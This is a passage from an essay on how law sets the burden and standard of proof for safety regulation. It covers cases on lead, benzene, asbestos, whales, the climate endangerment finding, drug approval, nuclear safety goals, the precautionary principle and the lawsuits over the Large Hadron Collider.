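The study itself is fairly cheap, but delay can cost far more. The Department of Energy's median payment to contractors was $1.4 million per statement, according to the same report. If a $1 billion project would earn 7% a year, each year of delay costs $70 million, or 50 times that payment. If the project is a wind farm that would replace a coal plant, the delay also prolongs the coal plant's pollution. A duty to disclose therefore has a low action threshold only if agencies can carry it out quickly.

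The benefits are harder to measure. Courts ordered reviews of pool fires and of an attack on Diablo Canyon, and after both reviews the NRC did what it had planned to do. But such cases may understate the Act's influence, because opponents can't challenge a dangerous plan that an agency drops before publishing it.

The agency also decides which disasters are credible, and it may want the project to go ahead. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling and also collected the government's royalties from it. In 2009 it exempted BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from a separate environmental review. In its broader studies of drilling in the Gulf, it had assumed a large spill would be a few thousand barrels. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing more than three million barrels of oil into the sea.

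## How much proof does a safety regulator need?

An environmental review ends with a document, but a safety regulator can ban a product or shut down a plant. Its mistakes can do much more harm, so the law usually requires it to have more evidence. How much it needs depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In the United States, an agency that wants to restrict a fuel, an industrial chemical or a workplace practice generally has to show that it is dangerous. But the maker of a new drug or the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that the product is safe enough before anyone may use it.

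### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by the 1970s cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. Everyone agreed that large doses of lead are poisonous, but researchers could not isolate the harm done by exhaust, because people also took in lead from food and some children ate flakes of old paint. Researchers also had no unexposed population for comparison and could not ethically expose volunteers to lead. In 1973 the EPA nevertheless ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

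The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel struck down the EPA's rule on lead additives. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel required facts showing that lead from exhaust, by itself, caused a significant health hazard to much of the population.

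The full D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling 5–4 in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane endangers a town even if it misses it. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so the EPA could act on "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or on a greater risk of a lesser one. His main precedent was *Reserve Mining*, the case about asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior. He would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when the evidence was at the frontier of science. The agency could rely on trends, theory and preliminary data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

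Wright also rejected the idea that each source of lead must be dangerous on its own. If food and exhaust each contributed 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, neither alone would make a person ill, but the total of 60 could. Under the manufacturers' test, the EPA could never have regulated exhaust in that case, even if the combination made people ill.

The danger turned out to be larger than the EPA had thought. Researchers found that lead lowers children's intelligence at levels far below those that worried the EPA in 1973. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, mainly because refiners removed lead from petrol and manufacturers stopped using it to seal food cans. But one success can't show how often suggestive evidence is right. Wright's test also covers only part of the action threshold, because it weighs the probability and severity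 of the harm but not the cost of a needless rule, which the EPA had kept down by ordering a gradual reduction instead of a ban.

### One in a thousand and one in a billion

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents, causes leukaemia at high concentrations, but OSHA had little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million. OSHA's policy put the burden of proof on employers. It assumed that no level of a cancer-causing chemical is safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

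The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Five justices agreed on the result but not the reasons. Justice Stevens, writing for four of them, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers at "significant risk". Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that the risk was more likely than not significant. As in *Sony*, the ordinary standard of proof applied to whether the risk passed a threshold, and that threshold could be far below 50%.

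Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He left OSHA to choose a threshold in this range, which spans a factor of a million.

The two examples also use different units, since one gives the risk from a single drink of water and the other gives the risk from a long period of breathing. Someone who drank five glasses of that water a day for 70 years would face a risk of about 1 in 7,800. If all 340 million Americans did so, about 43,000 would die of it. The same problem arose in the methyl bromide case.

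OSHA might have won by relying on an industry witness's estimate that the lower limit would save at most two lives every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per worker, half the level that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. But OSHA had not found that this risk was significant, and Stevens would not make that finding for it. He allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, "risking error on the side of overprotection".

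*Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* quotes Stevens telling a lawyer at the oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." OSHA restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after estimating that a working life at 10 parts per million would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan later estimated that exposures above 1 part per million during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. Some of the evidence behind the 1987 limit did not exist in 1978, so an earlier estimate of the risk might have been less accurate. But workers bore the burden of that uncertainty, as Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in dissent.

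### The ban on asbestos

The EPA spent ten years estimating risks and reviewing more than a hundred studies before it banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450–800 million, which is roughly $2–5 million per life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned the EPA's asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The EPA had compared a total ban with no further action, and had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The court held that the agency had to consider the options in turn, starting with the mildest, and that a ban required the most justification.

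Some of the court's criticisms were sound. The EPA had refused to assess the substitutes for asbestos, though some were known to cause cancer. It had also counted only the lives saved before 2000, even though asbestos diseases take decades to appear. By that count, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43–76 million per life saved. The EPA replied that the lives saved after 2000 would justify the cost, but it had not estimated how many.

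Asking how much harm would remain under a milder rule is also sensible, as Justice Breyer did about the Navy's sonar. But an agency with strong evidence against a product and poor data on one of several intermediate measures may end up imposing no new measure. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical already on the market, as Rothschild (2024) notes. The damage from asbestos itself was smaller than this suggests, because lawsuits and falling demand had already driven most of it out of American products.

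In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable and to consider them only when choosing a remedy. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some factories years to stop using it. *Chemical company drops challenge to EPA asbestos ban* (Borst, 2026) reports that the Trump administration chose to defend the rule. Industry groups called the rule too strict, while unions and health groups called it too weak.

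The case returned to the Fifth Circuit in June 2026. According to ADAO (2026), a campaign group suing for a stricter rule, the government's lawyer told the judges that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear what chemical it could ever ban. The judges seemed ready to side with the agency (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026), but they focused mainly on whether any of the challengers had standing, and asked for evidence of it (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case*, 2026).

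### Worst cases for whales

Stevens let OSHA err on the side of protection in interpreting incomplete data, but the D.C. Circuit refused to let a wildlife agency do so in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). About 368 North Atlantic right whales remained, and many were dying after getting caught in fishing gear. Officials traced only two deaths or serious injuries to American gear between 2010 and 2018, but they could not tell which country most of the gear came from, and many whales die unseen.

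The fisheries service resolved these doubts in the whales' favour. It estimated that federal lobster and crab fisheries were killing about 46 whales a decade, and it imposed restrictions that would cost lobstermen $50–90 million over six years. The service admitted that its model of the whales' future "very likely" overestimated the chance of decline.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that the Endangered Species Act did not permit this. The Act concerns actions "likely" to jeopardise a species, which he read as more likely than not. It also requires agencies to use the best available data, not the most pessimistic. He observed that Congress says so when it wants extra caution, and gave the example of its instruction to the EPA to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". He added that worst cases "lie on all sides", since needless restrictions could also badly hurt fishing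 communities.

Cautious assumptions compound when an agency combines them. Suppose an estimate depends on five independent quantities, and for each one the agency picks a value so bad that there is only a 10% chance of anything worse. The chance that all five are at least that bad is 1 in 100,000. A reader who sees only the final estimate cannot tell how much caution went into it.

Ginsburg was less convincing about harms that nobody can estimate. He held that the service must disregard any effect it has no basis for reasonably predicting. If a fishery might kill no whales or 40 a decade, and nobody can say which is more likely, disregarding the deaths amounts to assuming the best case. Allan argues in *Turning Tides* that the ruling limits the protection of endangered species. In this case, Congress had already declared in 2022 that the existing restrictions were sufficient until the end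 of 2028.

### Who decides what "endanger" means

Wright upheld the lead rule partly because he gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the law. The Supreme Court later made such deference a general rule in *Chevron* (1984), requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six justices abandoned that rule and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

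*Loper Bright* affects how courts interpret the risk threshold more than how they review the evidence. A judge now decides whether "endanger" means a significant risk or a probable harm. But judges must still respect an agency's findings of fact, such as how much lead children absorb, and Congress can still expressly leave some judgements to an agency. Companies and campaigners can both benefit from the change, because courts also stop deferring to an agency's reading of the law when it wants to weaken a rule.

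The largest current dispute of this kind is over climate. After *Ethyl*, Congress rewrote parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Following *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases met this test. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012 and held that the agency did not have to specify a numerical level of risk. The finding became the legal basis for nearly all federal climate rules under the Act, as Daly explains in *Trump’s EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026).

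In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles that depended on it. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two reasons. The agency now reads the Act as giving it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, and it cites *Loper Bright* among the legal developments since 2009. It also concludes that the standards were futile because they could not materially affect the climate. The EPA did not attack the science in the final rule (Guillén and Chemnick, *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, 2026).

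The second ground concerns the benefit of acting, which is B in the formula for the action threshold. B is close to zero if a measure averts almost no harm. The EPA is right that no single country's car standards can stop climate change, but the same argument would apply to almost any source of greenhouse gases. The lead manufacturers similarly wanted the EPA to consider exhaust in isolation, an approach Wright compared to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill someone swallows. Preventing a small share of a very large harm can still be worth the cost, so the agency would need to compare the damage avoided with the $1.3 trillion it expects the repeal to save.

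Opponents of the repeal began suing in the D.C. Circuit on 18 February. Menton, who supports the repeal, reports that in April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments (2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). Environmental and health groups filed another suit in June over the procedure the EPA had followed (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In July about 20 states and their allies asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They objected that the EPA had based the futility argument on a new analysis whose methods and data it had not disclosed before the final rule (motion quoted in Menton 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*).

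### Proving that a drug works

Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug if it submitted safety data and the FDA did not object in time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, at first because she worried about nerve damage. Congress responded with a law that requires companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

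There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on the drug company. First, only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so a drug that nobody has tested is probably not worth taking. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962, it found that 1,051 of 3,443 products did not work as claimed. Second, the company controls the drug and can pay for the trials. Neither reason applies to most new consumer goods, which companies can sell without permission. Whether these reasons apply to AI models matters for proposals to license those models.

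The same rule also delays drugs that work. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the law changed in 1962, and calculated that patients had lost more than they gained. But the decline had begun before the change, and there were declines in other countries too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused only part of the American decline.

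The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to count the people harmed by delays in drug approval. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors in Britain were already using it, but it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs without these effects later saved many heart attack patients. The delay therefore protected Americans from practolol, but some probably died because they couldn't get the related drugs sooner.

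Better evidence comes from a change in the speed of review. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that, even on extreme assumptions, people lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that were approved in this period and later withdrawn. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Hiring more reviewers can reduce both delays to good drugs and approvals of unsafe ones, but hurrying reviewers tends to reduce delays by letting more unsafe drugs through.

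The right standard of proof also depends on the disease. The FDA usually wants a trial result that an ineffective drug would produce by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which cutoff would do the least total harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the cutoff was 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual rule. These figures depend on how the researchers weighed side effects against lost years of life, but they show how much harm a single standard can do when the stakes vary.

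Officials also have personal reasons to be cautious. Patients harmed by an approved drug can testify before Congress, but patients who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it could have helped them. The FDA does relax its demands for evidence for some serious diseases, often after pressure from patients' groups, which can draw attention to people who are dying while they wait.

### Putting a number on a meltdown

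A company that wants to build a reactor must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The company cannot do this with a trial, as a drug company can, because nobody can deliberately cause meltdowns to measure the harm. Engineers instead divide an accident into steps, such as a broken pipe followed by the failure of two pumps, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the estimates.

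The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For people living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal works out at about 5 in 10 million a year. Over 45 years that is about 1 in 44,000, far below the 1-in-1,000 risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant. The NRC uses the goals to guide its rules, but a plant doesn't have to prove that it meets them to get a licence.

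The NRC also uses a benchmark of one severely damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have accumulated about 20,000 years, which would imply two damaged cores at that rate. There have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This is weak evidence that the American estimates are too low, because accidents are so few and Chernobyl's design was so different from a modern American plant's. But operating experience has not confirmed the estimates either.

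A common error is to assume that failures are independent. If each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million demands. But if 1% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both fail together about once in 100,000 demands, or about ten times as often. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

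A numerical goal can also leave out much of the harm. Fukushima forced more than 150,000 people from their homes but caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so it would barely count under the NRC's first goal. Because the goals measure the danger to an individual, a plant near a large city can meet them as easily as one in a desert, even though an accident near the city would affect far more people.

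### Precaution in European and trade law

European regulators may act under the *precautionary principle*, which allows them to protect against serious harm without waiting for full scientific certainty. The principle is a basis of environmental policy under the EU's treaties, and EU courts also apply it to public health. Their leading judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU had banned this use in 1998 because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and also resist a related antibiotic that hospitals needed as a last resort.

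Pfizer, the only manufacturer, argued that nobody had shown this had happened. The EU's scientific committee had also advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern. The Court of First Instance nevertheless upheld the ban. It held that governments need not wait for conclusive proof or for people to fall ill, but cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The available scientific data had to adequately support the claim of danger, even if the danger's reality and extent remained uncertain.

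The court also required regulators to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed and, if they rejected their advisers' conclusion, to have scientific reasons of comparable quality. The EU met this test with laboratory evidence and other expert reports. Like the 1986 rule for American environmental reviews, the judgment set no minimum probability of harm. But the American rule only required agencies to discuss the danger, while a regulator who meets the court's test may ban the product.

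World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how cautious governments can be. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained that the ban was disguised protection for European farmers. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a permanent food safety measure must rest on a risk assessment, and that the precautionary principle could not override this requirement. It also ruled that a government could not justify such a measure only on the ground that science can never prove something perfectly safe.

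The Appellate Body's ruling still let governments follow a minority of respected scientists, and it did not require a minimum level of risk or a numerical estimate. The EU lost because its general studies linking hormones to cancer did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated that such meat would cause breast cancer in one of every million women, but he had not studied the question himself. The EU kept the ban and faced American and Canadian trade sanctions for years, until it settled the dispute by letting in more hormone-free beef.

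### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which Ginsburg quoted in the whale case, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong version of the principle cannot guide anyone. If regulators must prevent every possible serious harm until someone proves safety, they must ban a new drug because it may kill patients and also allow it because patients may die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some dangers, such as those of a new technology, and overlook others.

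Japan's response to Fukushima supports this objection. The country shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. They compared this with the deaths from the accident itself, but the shutdown could not have prevented an accident that had already happened. A fairer comparison would be with the deaths the shutdown could have been expected to prevent. Even so, a regulator looking only at radiation would have missed the deaths the shutdown caused.

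Defenders reply that hardly any law contains the version Sunstein attacks. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which most of the world's governments endorsed, says only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. *Pfizer* likewise required the EU to consider whether the ban was out of proportion to its aim. Sunstein accepts this weaker version but considers it obvious, though the lead manufacturers disputed it when they argued that the EPA had to wait for proof of actual harm.

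Others have tried to repair the stronger version of the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply it only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the chance. A regulator should then choose the option with the least bad worst case. Sunstein has defended a similar rule for some catastrophes. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, so regulators still need some evidence. People who stand to gain a great deal from a technology may deny that his third condition holds.

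Daniel Steel, another philosopher, proposes a consistency test: the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. If a possible danger justifies a measure, then an equally serious danger from the measure itself, supported by equally strong evidence, must count against it. The virginiamycin ban passes easily because slower livestock growth is a much smaller harm than untreatable infections. Closing a nuclear reactor may fail the test if a coal plant replaces it, because the evidence that coal smoke kills people is much stronger than the evidence that a particular reactor will melt down.

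## How have courts handled claims that new science could cause catastrophe?

The law usually specifies which dangers safety regulators should look for, such as cancer or a reactor accident. Some people fear disasters from new science that no such law covers, and they have gone to court instead.

The best-known example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border where CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Opponents believed it could destroy the Earth. Between 2008 and 2010 they lost cases in the United States, Switzerland and Germany, and at the European Court of Human Rights. None of these courts held a trial on the physics.

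### Black holes and strangelets

The opponents mainly feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and gradually swallow it. They also feared *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a kind of quark that ordinary atoms lack. If strangelets are stable and negatively charged, one might convert every atomic nucleus it touched until the whole planet had become strange matter.

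In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson traces the dispute to an older collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. In 1999 a reader named Walter Wagner asked *Scientific American* whether that machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He mentioned strangelets as a "speculative but quite respectable possibility", but called a strangelet disaster implausible. Brookhaven then asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a safety report, and three CERN physicists wrote a separate paper.

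Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, later found that both teams had misinterpreted their own figures. The CERN team had concluded that Brookhaven could safely run its collider for 500 million years, but its calculation was consistent with a high chance of disaster over that period. The Brookhaven team had said that an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the risk, under its most cautious assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error", though few people would be comfortable with a 1-in-5,000 chance of destroying the planet. After Kent objected, the team lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and stopped saying what risk was acceptable. It thought the real risk was far below either limit.

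The reasons for dismissing black holes changed twice in nine years.

| Year | Why physicists saw no danger | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole | In 2001 theorists calculated that the LHC might make one every second if space has hidden extra dimensions |
| 2003 | Tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted | In 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on that prediction, co-wrote a paper that called it an open question |
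| 2008 | Natural collisions would already have destroyed certain stars | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed the argument, and its authors answered part of his criticism |

The 2008 argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the LHC can produce. If these collisions made dangerous black holes, the Earth should no longer exist. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, while one made in a head-on collision at the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop the fast ones, and found eight suitable white dwarfs, the compact remains of dead stars. Since these stars still exist, the two physicists concluded that the LHC could not make a black hole that would consume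 the Earth quickly enough to matter.

Official confidence grew faster than the evidence supporting it. Giddings and Mangano saw "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues drew on that work in CERN's 2008 safety report and wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". A CERN committee then announced that the report had excluded "any possibility" of danger.

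Johnson treats the changing arguments as a warning that the theory was too new to rely on. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the 2008 paper kept evaporation as its first argument and added the stars as a backup. Adding a backup is a sign of thoroughness, but the 1999 assurance, which was supposed to hold for the foreseeable future, failed within two years.

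### What the judges decided

CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from lawsuits there, and a Swiss court dismissed a case for that reason. In Hawaii, Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the American agencies that helped pay for the LHC. They argued that the agencies were required to prepare an environmental impact statement.

The National Environmental Policy Act requires environmental impact statements only for "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal district court in Hawaii found that U.S. involvement in the Large Hadron Collider did not qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without considering standing or the science. She wrote that the debate "is of concern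 to more than just the physicists", but she thought it belonged in politics. An electrical fault had shut down the collider a week before the ruling, and repairs took more than a year.

In August 2010 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), upheld the dismissal on different grounds. It held that Wagner lacked standing because he had alleged only "potential adverse consequences" and no credible threat. It added that a ruling for Wagner would change nothing, because the United States did not control CERN, which was not a party to the case. That second reason alone was enough to decide the appeal. The judges rejected the alleged threat in a few sentences, without discussing the evidence for it. Their ruling is not a binding precedent. The collider was already running at half its full energy when they ruled, according to *LHC lawsuit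 case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010).

Tan reports that the government had also argued that the injury was not personal to the plaintiffs, because the collider could affect them only by destroying the whole world. Neither court adopted this argument, which would keep every threat to all of humanity out of federal court. Wilczek and other physicists submitted a brief against the plaintiffs. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which represented physicists on appeal, called the claim "purely speculative".

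The German case came closest to a ruling on the danger itself. A woman argued that Germany's constitution required the state to protect her life by using its CERN membership to stop the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it. The court held that she had to show a conceivable link between the experiments and the disaster she feared, even if that disaster was the destruction of the Earth. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court said she could not "give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" and that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

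Requiring a coherent account is a sensible minimum, similar to the European rule against acting on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Without it, anyone could stop any research by predicting a large enough disaster. The appeal to scientific opinion is weaker, because the scientists who understood the question best mostly belonged to a field whose members wanted to run the experiment.

### Why judges can neither check the physics nor trust the physicists

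Johnson's article centres on this conflict of interest. He argues that a judge could not have evaluated the physics, especially when a hearing on a preliminary injunction may take place only ten days after the defendant receives notice. John Ellis, the CERN physicist who helped write the safety report, suggested that even physicists from other fields might struggle with the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

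Judges normally rely on experts in such cases, but Johnson writes that the experts here feared for either their livelihoods or their lives. American judges screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory and whether the field generally accepts it. Nobody can safely test whether a machine will destroy the Earth, and general acceptance is weak evidence when the complaint is that the whole field misjudged its own experiment.

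Assigning a dollar value to extinction does not solve the problem either. Judge Posner, who devised the injunction formula, estimated in a 2004 book that the Brookhaven collider would do $100 million more harm than good. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of it each year. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses with others that seemed just as reasonable and got a net benefit of $1.1 billion. He appears to have left out a step in which Posner doubled the loss to account for future generations. Including it reduces the benefit to roughly $900 million, so changing the two guesses still turns a net loss into a net benefit.

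He proposes that judges examine how likely the scientists are to be wrong, without deciding whether they are. A judge would ask four questions:

1. Is the theory behind the safety argument new or changing quickly?
2. How likely are errors in the data, assumptions or calculations?
3. Could group loyalty or wishful thinking have led the scientists to overlook a danger?
4. Did the people who assessed the risk stand to gain from a favourable answer?

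CERN does poorly on several of these. Five members of its own theory division, including Mangano, wrote its 2008 report, and CERN had already approved a visiting post for Giddings. The measurements for five of the eight white dwarfs came from a single paper. Johnson would let plaintiffs obtain internal documents and question scientists under oath. He thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the LHC.

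Johnson's questions are a good test of a safety assurance, and lawyers already ask witnesses who is paying them. But an unreliable assurance is not evidence of danger. Most large laboratories have deadlines and employees who want their project to succeed, so a judge who required no other evidence could halt almost any big experiment. Judges may also be no better at recognizing wishful thinking than at checking equations. For example, when Ellis asked a CERN audience who believed that black holes would be stable, he joked about the laser pointer in his hand. Johnson interpreted the joke as pressure on dissenters, but Ellis may not have meant it that way.

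The critics' claims deserve the same scrutiny. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, calculated that black holes from the LHC might end the world in just over five years. Two journals rejected his work, and a specialist in gravity found it inconsistent. Plaga argued more carefully that some risk remained, and suggested raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano replied to one of his two main arguments but did not mention the other. A judge who cannot follow the physics can still notice an unanswered objection and order a reply. If the order proved unnecessary, it would do much less harm than a needless shutdown.

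Johnson's proposal also faces a legal obstacle. He relied on the lenient "serious questions" test, but under *Winter* plaintiffs must also show that irreparable harm is likely, and Johnson did not think it was. He found some support in a 1946 case about a coal mine that threatened to cause landslides onto a railway, in which the Sixth Circuit said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". No court could apply that rule literally, because running the railway also put lives at risk.

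### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues, three philosophers then at Oxford, expressed part of this problem as a formula. When scientists calculate a very small risk, they are really calculating what the risk is if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

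The vertical bar means "given that". The first product is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, and the second is the chance that it is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported risk. Because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

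A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. An early paper on strangelets involved about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when lives were at stake. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's designers failed to account for a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

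For the LHC, the philosophers counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths, the risk from a flawed argument must stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for further analysis before CERN went ahead.

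The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean the bridge will fall. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, space would need hidden dimensions of the right kind, and the black holes would have to form, survive, stay in the planet and grow fast. If each of these five conditions had a 1-in-10 chance once the earlier ones were met, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100,000. With a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, the total would be one in a billion, or 6.5 expected deaths, well below the limit of 1,000. These figures are no better founded than the philosophers', but they show that we can't settle the matter with the formula alone.

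The known flaws in the collider safety arguments offer a little evidence about whether such flaws hide real dangers. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to, because nobody would be left to notice if it had been destroyed. By then Brookhaven had run its collider for five years, relying on safety reports that missed this. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Like the errors that Kent found, this flaw concealed no known danger, but a few such cases cannot show that the next flaw will be harmless.

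A second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk, but arguments that share a theory or an author can fail for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend that other scientists repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to prove that the danger is real.

Judges can use the formula to discount extreme claims of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. Any scientist's argument is far more likely than that to be wrong. A judge should treat such a figure as no more reassuring than one in a billion, and ask who has checked the argument.

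### The bacteria that had to wait

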